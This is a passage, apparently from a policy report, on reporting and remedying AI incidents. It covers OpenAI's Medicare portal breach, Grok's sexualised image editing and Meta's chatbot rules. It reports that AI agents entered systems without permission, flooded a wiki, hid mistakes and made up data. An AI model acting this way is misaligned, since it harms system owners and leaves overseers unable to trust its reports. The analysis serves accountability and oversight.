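The EU AI Act has a broader definition. For the most powerful general-purpose models, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The act requires a report "without undue delay". Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code sets the deadline in days. OpenAI has signed the whole code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

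| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | No company duty to publish individual reports |
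| EU AI Act and code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No company duty to publish individual reports |

Under the European code, a company must also update the authorities at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It is the only one of the three sets of rules that requires reporting through to an incident's resolution.

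All these reports go to authorities. The public receives documents such as safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, but those mostly describe what a company expects before anything has gone wrong. Privacy laws may require a company to warn people whose personal data has leaked, but otherwise someone choosing between two chatbots has no legal right to know whether either has recently caused a serious incident.

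The American definitions also leave out most harm from ordinary products. California would not have required a report about GPT-4o's flattery or the talking teddy bear. A narrow definition keeps a small office from getting more reports than it can handle, but the office will then see few of the lesser incidents that might warn of a larger one.

Every reporting deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, becomes aware of it or determines that it happened. None limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. A company with poor monitoring has less to report, so it can comply with the law more easily than one that searches thoroughly for incidents.

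### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was part of the company's internal training and testing, not a product on sale. But the handling of the break-in is unusually well documented, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November.

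Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from these documents. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent entered the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access.

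| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Start to detection | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Detection to notice | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Detection to containment | 12 August or earlier to about 14 September, when staff were strengthening the portal | About 33 days or more |
| Containment to lasting fix | From mid-September | No clear end date |

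Containment is hard to date because the agent's intrusion and the flaw it used were separate dangers. The intrusion seems to have ended on its own in June, but the flaw remained, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Only Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could repair the portal, and it could not start until it knew about the flaw, so late notice also delayed containment.

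OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing past training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. The review covered billions of runs, which makes a delay of several weeks easier to understand. But the discovery also shows that nobody noticed when an agent entered a government system without permission.

The 29 days that passed before OpenAI notified the agencies are harder to defend. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had waited because it wanted to finish investigating first and then send a full report. It conceded that it ought to have passed on its early findings before that. A short warning would have needed only the name of the website, the date and a rough description of the flaw. The agency could then have started repairs while OpenAI continued investigating.

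OpenAI also chose a poor way to report the incident. It emailed a public address for reporting security flaws and described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. This resembles the routine in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which generally has the company follow the recipient's own reporting procedure. That routine suits an engineer who notices a flaw in someone else's software, but here OpenAI's own agent had exploited the flaw to enter a government computer, so the message needed to reach someone senior the same day.

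Services Australia also lost time. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but Information Age found that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of the incident only nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that developers set up lines of communication with governments in advance. If each side had known a telephone number for the other, they would probably have avoided most of this delay.

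The reporting laws would probably not have helped. The breach caused no known death or injury, so it does not appear to meet California's definition, and the European rules protect people in the EU. If the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it sent its email. The agent's intrusion would still have gone unnoticed for 54 days.

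Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", Fortune reported on 24 September in *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologized for the intrusions and its response to them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on cyber risks from AI (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the breach (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

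Kwon also described new measures to prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Introducing a measure does not show that it works, so we cannot treat the date of the hearing as the date of a lasting fix. To confirm a fix, someone outside OpenAI would need to test whether its agents still enter systems without permission, and whether an alarm now goes off when they do.

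### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI was late to share news outside Australia too. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). According to The Next Web, Reuters had found that the company's leaders had known about the episode for weeks.

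Part of the explanation is how OpenAI classified the two events. It treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, with an established response routine. It treated the wiki episode as a research finding about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something other than what its developer intended. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company argued that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. It described that gap fairly, but when a model changes someone else's website, as it did here, the owner deserves to know, however the developer classifies the event.

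OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September, eleven days after the promise, with six reports about behaviour from the previous six months. The cases included models that hid mistakes and made up data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The public therefore typically learned of an incident three to five months after it happened.

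Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model had entered real computer systems outside the company during a cybersecurity test that Anthropic had wrongly left connected to the internet. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, blamed the faulty set-up but also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

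OpenAI's nineteen cases against Anthropic's four do not show which company has the safer models or is more open. OpenAI's list includes behaviour that stayed within the company, while Anthropic's four all affected outsiders. Anthropic also describes many lesser incidents in its system cards, the long documents it publishes with new models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that draws partly on public documents, took 21 cases from recent Anthropic system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic looks seven times worse by that count, but it may only have reported more. The catalogue also notes that many public accounts give too little information to grade an incident confidently.

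Unlike separate announcements, OpenAI's framework gives outsiders a published rule to check later cases against. Its main weakness is that it is voluntary and OpenAI investigates itself. For each case, both companies should publish the dates when the behaviour began, when staff noticed it, when they stopped it and when they told anyone affected. Readers could then compare how quickly the companies responded, which a count of cases cannot show.

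### Honest companies and attackers

Companies can object that disclosure puts honest developers at a disadvantage. A developer that searches billions of old runs and publishes what it finds will get worse headlines than one that never looks. The catalogue's numbers show how easily this could happen. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same problem with corrections, since a cautious company that withdraws a model loses customers while its competitors keep theirs.

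The objection is partly right. Suppose admitting an incident costs a company $10 million in lost business, while being caught hiding it costs $40 million. A company that cares only about money will stay silent whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below 25%. Adding SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation to the cost of being caught lowers that threshold only to about 24%.

Companies can also earn credit for honesty. When OpenAI described problems with an internal model it had taken offline to build better safeguards, *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the commentator thezvi, praised both the pause and the candid report. In Australia, much of the anger was about the delay. These examples cannot show that concealment usually fails, because nobody can count the incidents that companies have successfully hidden.

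The better approach is to require every developer to report the same kinds of incident in the same form, so that an honest company no longer stands out for having reported one. Regulators can also treat prompt reporting as a reason for leniency and penalize late reporting more than the incident itself. For less serious incidents, companies could share what they learned anonymously. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two incidents that companies shared this way. Anonymous reports help other developers avoid the same fault but don't help customers choose a product, so they are a poor substitute for public disclosure of serious harm.

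The other objection is that a detailed report can teach attackers how to repeat an attack. For this reason, Ee and colleagues recommended that the owners of databases of attack methods strongly consider limiting public access. Computer security has long dealt with this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected organization privately, gives it time to repair the flaw, and publishes the details afterwards.

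The risk of helping attackers justifies delaying the publication of some details, but not failing to tell the victim. A private warning to Services Australia in August would not have helped attackers. Without one, the portal stayed open for another month to anyone who found the same flaw.

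## Remediation and the case of Grok's image editing

Remediation means repairing the harm a product has done, removing its cause and showing that the fix works. Warning people lets them protect themselves, and fixing the product protects later users, but neither makes up for harm already done. Remediation involves four tasks, and a company can do one well while neglecting the rest.

In the case of the medicines chatbot that confused two drugs and put a customer in hospital, the firm acknowledges the harm by telling its customers plainly what the chatbot got wrong. It establishes responsibility by finding out who could have prevented the mistake, which might be its own testers, the manager who approved the launch or the model's developer. It repairs the harm, as far as money can, by paying for the hospital stay and the lost wages. It removes the cause by correcting the chatbot so that it no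 longer confuses the two names. That correction protects later customers but doesn't cover the first one's losses, so the firm needs to provide both the correction and the payment.

### What usually follows an incident

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines how often each of these things happens, using 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository run by volunteers. The incidents date from before December 2024 and involve many kinds of AI, from chatbots to facial recognition. The researchers read every entry and found 671 in which someone had done more than issue a statement. From a random 200 of these, they identified ten kinds of response, which they grouped by four goals: acknowledgement, attribution, remedy and reform.

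The language model GPT-4 Turbo then read the summary of each incident and the linked articles, and labelled which responses had occurred and who had made them. Its labels were correct 87% of the time for the responses and 79% of the time for who made them, on 200 incidents that people had also labelled.

| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
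| Attribution | 47% | Investigations (34%), legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines and other penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removing content or recalling a product (11%), design changes (11%), new laws or policies (7%), discontinuing a product or feature (4%) |

The record is worse than the table suggests. A statement counts as acknowledgement even if the company denies everything, as when Tesla published a car's logs to suggest that the driver had caused a crash. Remedy includes fines, which go to governments, so the 6% for compensation is a better measure of what victims received. AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53.

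The counts of rare responses are also the least certain. Compensation appears in only 65 incidents, so a few dozen wrong labels would change that figure a lot. The repository relies mostly on news reports, which miss private settlements, and many of the lawsuits were still undecided. But even if the true number of payments were twice as high, about seven in eight incidents would still have ended without payment.

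In a larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three repositories, including AIAAIC, with one news article for each, and classified the responses in 6,893 of them with the help of language models. They started from an existing MIT list of measures for reducing AI risk, but it didn't cover much of what people do after something goes wrong. So they added four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market controls, and avoidance and denial. About four in five of the classified entries contained at least one response from the added categories.

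Giving denial its own category improves on Xiao and colleagues' scheme. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that a denial can prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need to act. But their taxonomy records only what the press reported, so a company's announcement that it has restricted a feature counts as a restriction whether or not anything changed.

### Showing that a fix works

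To find out whether anything changed, testers can start by repeating the request that caused the harm. They have to repeat it many times, because a generative model can answer the same request differently each time. If the fault appeared in 5% of attempts and the repair did nothing, testers who try 20 times still have a 36% chance of seeing no failure. With 60 attempts, that chance falls below 5%.

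Testers should then try close variants, such as the same request in other words, in another language or in two steps. A filter that looks for one forbidden word will pass the first test but fail this one. They should also check every version of the product, including the app, the website, the paid tier and the interface for outside developers, because a company may repair the version in the news and forget the others. People outside the company should repeat all of these tests, because its own staff know what they built the repair to stop and may test little else.

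The test should also include harmless requests, since a product that refuses everything would pass all the other checks. The number of attempts needed depends on how many people use the product. After 300 attempts without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If users make 10,000 such requests a day, there could still be about 100 failures a day.

### Grok from December to mid-January

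Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI owned the social network X at the time and has since become part of Musk's SpaceX. Grok has its own account on X, so anyone can write to it beneath a stranger's photo, and its reply appears publicly in the same thread.

People had been using Grok to undress women in pictures since at least May 2025. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. A request such as "put her in a bikini" was enough. Interest surged after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini two days later, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

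News of the images spread in early January. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The account publishes text that the chatbot generates, so this apparent acknowledgement does not show that anyone at xAI had accepted that the safeguards had lapses. The company answered journalists with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini.

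X first let only paying users request images from the Grok account. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January and most other reports to 9 January. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still have Grok undress strangers in photos. Futurism pointed out that X had restricted who could use the feature but not what it would do. People who didn't pay could still use an "Edit image" button on X, or Grok's separate app and website.

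On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reported that the restriction applied to paying users too, and that X also blocked some image generation by location. Gizmodo noted that the rules differed depending on whether someone wrote to the Grok account or opened the Grok tab on X.

### How many images

Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, most likely showed women in a sexualised way.

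The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the eleven days beginning 29 December. With AI assistance, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling these figures up to all 4.6 million images from that period gives about three million sexualised images, of which roughly 23,000 showed children.

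The two shares, 41% and 65%, are compatible because the newspaper counted only women and says it counted conservatively, while CCDH included men and children and treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The figure for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if all 101 were classified correctly. Musk and CCDH are opponents, as he sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X, but the newspaper's separate analysis found numbers of the same order of magnitude.

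Neither method measured consent. Some people must have asked for pictures of themselves, and some pictures may have shown nobody real, so three million is not the number of victims. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research finding that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### Did the January fix work?

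The restriction of 14 January did badly on all four checks at first. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that multiple reports suggested the block was not yet in place. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis. But it still accepted close variants, and put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The other versions of the product, Grok's app and website, still let users make sexual content in private.

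Outsiders kept finding faults after that. Reuters tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualised images even when users said outright that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's October article *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit fakes still on Grok's platform. That is partly a separate failure, because blocking new images does not remove old ones. Virginia's investigators tested Grok again in the autumn and got inconsistent results, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026).

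X removed part of the cause. Bikini pictures largely stopped appearing under strangers' photos. This helped the women concerned, because having such a picture appear beneath one's own post, in front of friends and colleagues, is a harm of its own. But the model could still make the pictures, and a user who made one privately could post it anywhere.

### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

Three countries blocked Grok. The Philippines restored access after five days, Malaysia after twelve and Indonesia after about three weeks.

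The investigations have been much slower. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened one into X on 12 January. It was still gathering evidence and had made no findings when it updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), in October. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* reported that the investigation doesn't cover xAI, which built the model, because of the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act. The split between developer and deployer therefore benefited xAI, even though one group owned both companies.

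The European Commission was also still investigating X in early December under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission had fined X €120 million in late 2025 for older breaches, including one over its blue checkmarks, not for the images. X is contesting that fine in court with the support of the US government (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). In France, police searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk stayed away from a hearing in April. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

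On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits over the images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both states argue that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The courts have not yet ruled. Penalties can reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, according to Popular AI, so the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. If an Oregon court found 100 misleading statements, the maximum would be $2.5 million, a very small sum for SpaceX. The states also want the companies to hand over any gains from the violations and want court orders against further ones, which could matter more than the money if they specified what Grok must refuse.

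By early December, eleven months after the images appeared, neither the British nor the European investigation had produced a penalty for them. Meanwhile, lawmakers had added a rule to the EU's AI Act that, from 2 December, prohibits AI-generated sexual content showing people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that new provisions are the best way forward while the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones. Her doubt seems justified, at least for sexual images of children, which nobody disputes are illegal.

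### Was it a responsible release?

The company can't reasonably defend itself by saying this harm was hard to foresee, because apps that undress people in photos had existed for years. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the Digital Services Act and found that none assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". She also cites the Washington Post's reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. If that is right, the company can hardly have tested the feature thoroughly, though a single tester typing the obvious request would probably have found the fault.

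xAI did have a rule about nudity. On the day of the January restrictions, Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity only for imaginary adults, within what an R-rated film would show, and that this would vary with local law. That is a defensible line for a product for adults. But a rule about what the model should refuse is only a safeguard if the model refuses it.

The limits on access didn't match the risk either. Account restrictions such as the paywall control who can request an edit, but the person at risk was the one in the photo, who might not have known the feature existed. X could have let people edit only pictures they had posted themselves. Some users would still have uploaded a stranger's photo, but that would have taken an extra step, and the result would not have appeared under the victim's own post.

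Monitoring was the easy part, because Grok posted the images publicly on a network its developer owned. Outsiders could count them within days. The company was evidently tracking its traffic, since X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that engagement was the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

X was slow to act on what it saw. By the newspaper's estimate, Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, about a million appeared between 3 January, when the account's post about lapses was in the news, and the paywall on the 8th. X could have switched off image editing for everyone on the first day and restored it once it was fixed. This would have caused little disruption, because few people depend on editing strangers' photos the way an ambulance service might depend on a model.

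In January X said that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. After the states sued, X's safety team said that users had deliberately got around the safeguards, and that the company had tightened its protections and was working with law enforcement. In July xAI sued one such user, who had made sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

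A company that automatically answers these requests hundreds of thousands of times a day can't put the whole responsibility on the users who make them. Those users share the blame, and suing the worst offenders is reasonable. Some of them surely worked hard to defeat the filters, but that explains little of what happened in early January, when a plain request of a few words was enough.

The public could verify a good deal because researchers could collect the images Grok posted openly, though X deserves little of the credit. Images people made privately in the app were much harder to study, and the January restrictions did not apply to them.

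### Pressure and timing

X changed Grok several times in 2026, usually within days of some new pressure.

| 2026 | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2–7 January | News reports spread, French ministers alert prosecutors, Ofcom contacts X | A post from Grok's account promises a fix |
| 8–9 January | Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, says all options are on the table, including a ban | X limits image requests to paying users |
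| 10–14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, Ofcom and California open investigations | X restricts edits of real people for all users |
| 16–21 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | xAI commits to removing certain tools, and the block ends |
| February–March | Police search X's Paris offices, three teenagers in Tennessee sue xAI | xAI limits image generation in the app and on the website to subscribers |
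| By October | Ofcom finds that some unverified accounts can see pornography on X | X corrects the fault immediately |

The events on the left of each row may not have caused those on the right. So much happened in January that almost any change would have followed some threat by a day or two. The paywall and Starmer's remark came so close together that it isn't certain which was first. Engineers may have been working on the restrictions of 14 January since the first reports, in which case the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia didn't affect when the restrictions arrived. X also had other reasons to act; for example, making millions of images costs money, and a paywall brings some in.

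Some details are better evidence of the effect of pressure than the order of events. X blocked certain images by location, which suggests it was responding to national laws, because a company that just wanted to stop making such images would have done so everywhere. The Philippine government lifted its block after xAI made a specific commitment, which looks like a bargain. X also corrected a fault that Ofcom had identified in X's age checks, and it's hard to think of another reason for the timing. Ofcom adds that this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation.

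X also first restricted the public account, where critics could see the images. The app and the website, where the images were private, stayed open to anyone until March and to subscribers after that. X could have been reacting to embarrassment or dealing with the largest problem first. Only the company's internal messages from those weeks could show which, and the lawsuits may make some of them public.

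### What people in the images can obtain

People shown in these images usually want them removed first. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. It also requires platforms that host users' posts to offer a way to request removal, take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties, and the act does not let victims sue a platform for ignoring them.

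The removal duty did not take effect until 19 May 2026, so victims in January could not yet use it. It also covers only intimate images, which the law defines by nudity or sexual conduct. An image edited to show a woman in a bikini would generally fall outside that definition, as would many of the images counted in the two estimates.

If the rate at which people view a post on a social network halves every six hours, more than 99% of the people who will ever see it have seen it after 48 hours. Removing an image at that point is still worthwhile, because it keeps the image from a future employer who searches for the person's name, but it cannot prevent most of the humiliation. A block in the model can prevent it, because the image is never made.

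A platform may also appear to remove an image without doing so. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges in a lawsuit of 18 November that users had Grok post sexualised pictures of her, some without her hijab. She reported them around 2 January. According to her complaint, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), X hid the images from her while everyone else could still see them. She has not yet had to prove this in court. If it is true, a victim checking from her own account would have believed the images were gone, so anyone testing a removal should check from a second account.

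Deleting a post may not be a complete remedy either. A proposed class action from August alleges that xAI uses abusive images generated by Grok as training material, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. That claim is also unproven. If a court accepts it, a complete remedy would have to include the training data, and perhaps the model trained on it.

Victims who want compensation have to go to court, where they may have to describe the images in public. In July a federal judge in California allowed a group of women to sue xAI under pseudonyms, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September a judge refused to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Those rulings let the case continue,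 but they don't decide whether xAI owes the women anything. Virginia's suit also asks for restitution, but for consumers, so it may not help a woman who never used X and whose photo somebody else uploaded.

Victims can also pursue the person who made the request, if they can identify them. By early March, Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images, about half involving suspected child abuse material. A conviction may deter others, but a user with little money cannot pay much in damages, and it may be impossible to sue or prosecute a user in another country.

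## How journalists and outside testers find faults

Outsiders supplied much of the evidence about Grok by counting the images it generated and repeating the requests after X announced a fix. Reporters revealed that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter months before the attack, and a consumer group bought the talking teddy bear and exposed its faults. None of them needed the companies' permission, but they had to work without most of the companies' records.

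### Inside and outside auditors

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific system against stated expectations, made to hold someone accountable. By this definition, a reporter who checks a chatbot against its maker's published promises is auditing it. Auditors count as internal if they have a contract with the company they examine, and external otherwise. The researchers collected 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022 and also looked at journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies.

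Internal auditors can usually see far more than external auditors, but they typically work to limit the company's liability and check that it follows the rules, and the company often chooses and pays them. External auditors choose their subjects based on the needs of the people they serve. They struggle to get information, have little legal protection, and may face retaliation or attacks on their methods once they publish.

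Journalists and academics tend to produce different evidence. Some academic audits examine training data or an open model that stands in for a commercial one, while reporters are more likely to test the product their readers use. Reporters can also publish quickly and protect a source who leaks a document. Academics usually take longer and describe their methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work.

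Outside testers can find faults that official testers miss. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST's regular test of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups until an outside audit drew attention to them. When NIST measured them, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

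### What each method can prove

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How a product treats a certain kind of user, such as a 13-year-old | How many real users behave like the test account |
| Repeated prompts | How often the answers are wrong, and whether that changes | Whether real users ask those questions |
| Leaked documents | What the company knew or allowed | How often the product behaved that way |
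| Court records | What employees wrote at the time or said under oath | Whether one side's allegations are true, until a court decides |
| Interviews with those harmed | What happened to a person and what it cost them | How common the harm is, and often whether the product caused it |
| Complaints from users | That a fault exists, including one nobody thought to test for | How common it is, since satisfied users rarely write in |

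Test accounts work best when they differ in only one respect. If testers ask the same questions many times from two accounts, one of them a teenager's, a consistent difference in the answers is probably due to age.

Repeating prompts on a large scale can also show how a product changes over time. During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). But even a collection this large does not settle what counts as a biased answer. MIT researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy because they were still working out how to analyse their data (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

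Court records are valuable mainly because a court can force a company to hand over internal messages. The complaint that opens a lawsuit is much weaker evidence than those messages. For instance, the claim that X hid sexualised pictures only from the woman who had reported them is still just her account.

Ordinary users find faults without setting out to test anything. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping showed only Madland. When he posted about this, other users tried their own pictures, built on each other's results and offered counter-evidence. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before introducing it but had not foreseen how people would use it.

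In the cases Shen and colleagues studied, a user noticed a problem, others heard about it, the group tested explanations and, ideally, the company fixed the fault. These user audits can find faults that professional audits miss, because users know things the testers don't. One product team spent many months removing gender and racial bias from a tool that captions images. After the launch, the team learned from users that the tool was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

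People are more likely to post an image crop that looks racist than one that looks normal, so the number of bad examples online is a poor measure of the error rate. Researchers can treat what users find as a hypothesis and test it on pictures chosen in advance.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published a report by Jeff Horwitz about an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI assistant and its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

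The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one example the rules deemed acceptable, a chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let the assistant argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and write a false story about the health of a living British royal if it added that the story was untrue.

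Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent it questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to provide the new version.

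A company can dismiss one shocking conversation as a malfunction, but this is much harder when its own rules list the behaviour as acceptable. Willison (2025) considered such rules among the best available descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and wished AI companies were more open about them.

The document could not show how often Meta's chatbots had spoken to children in this way. It also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it set only an outer limit on what the chatbots could say. However, the Wall Street Journal had already found Meta's chatbots flirting and engaging in sexual role-play with teenagers. The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together, because the conversations show that the behaviour occurred and the rules show that it was not simply an accident.

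The day after the story appeared, the Republican senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Meta to preserve its records and hand over documents. He complained that the company had retracted the rules only after they came to light. The Democratic senator Ed Markey again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham later won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on Meta that included the story.

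Deleting a paragraph from a rulebook does not show that a chatbot has changed, especially if it was already trained under the old rules. To find out, someone would have to open test accounts registered as teenagers' and try the conversations that the rules used to allow.

### Making a finding hard to dismiss

A company that dislikes a test can object that the examples were too few, that someone edited the screenshots, that the testers used the wrong version, or that nobody talks to a chatbot that way. Testers can prepare for these objections by stating how many prompts they tried and how they chose them, saving every full output, recording exactly which product they used, and asking the company for a reply before they publish.

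Testers need to record the conditions of each test as well as the product's name. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists things that can change a chatbot's answer, including the date, the subscription, the user's location and language, earlier conversations and updates by the company. If testers don't record these details, the company can say that it has already fixed the problem, and nobody can tell whether the problem existed.

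The company's reply may correct a mistake before it reaches the public. It also commits the company to a statement that others can check later. Meta's reply to Reuters strengthened the story because nobody could plausibly call the document a forgery after the company had confirmed it.

### Seven chatbots and the 2026 midterms

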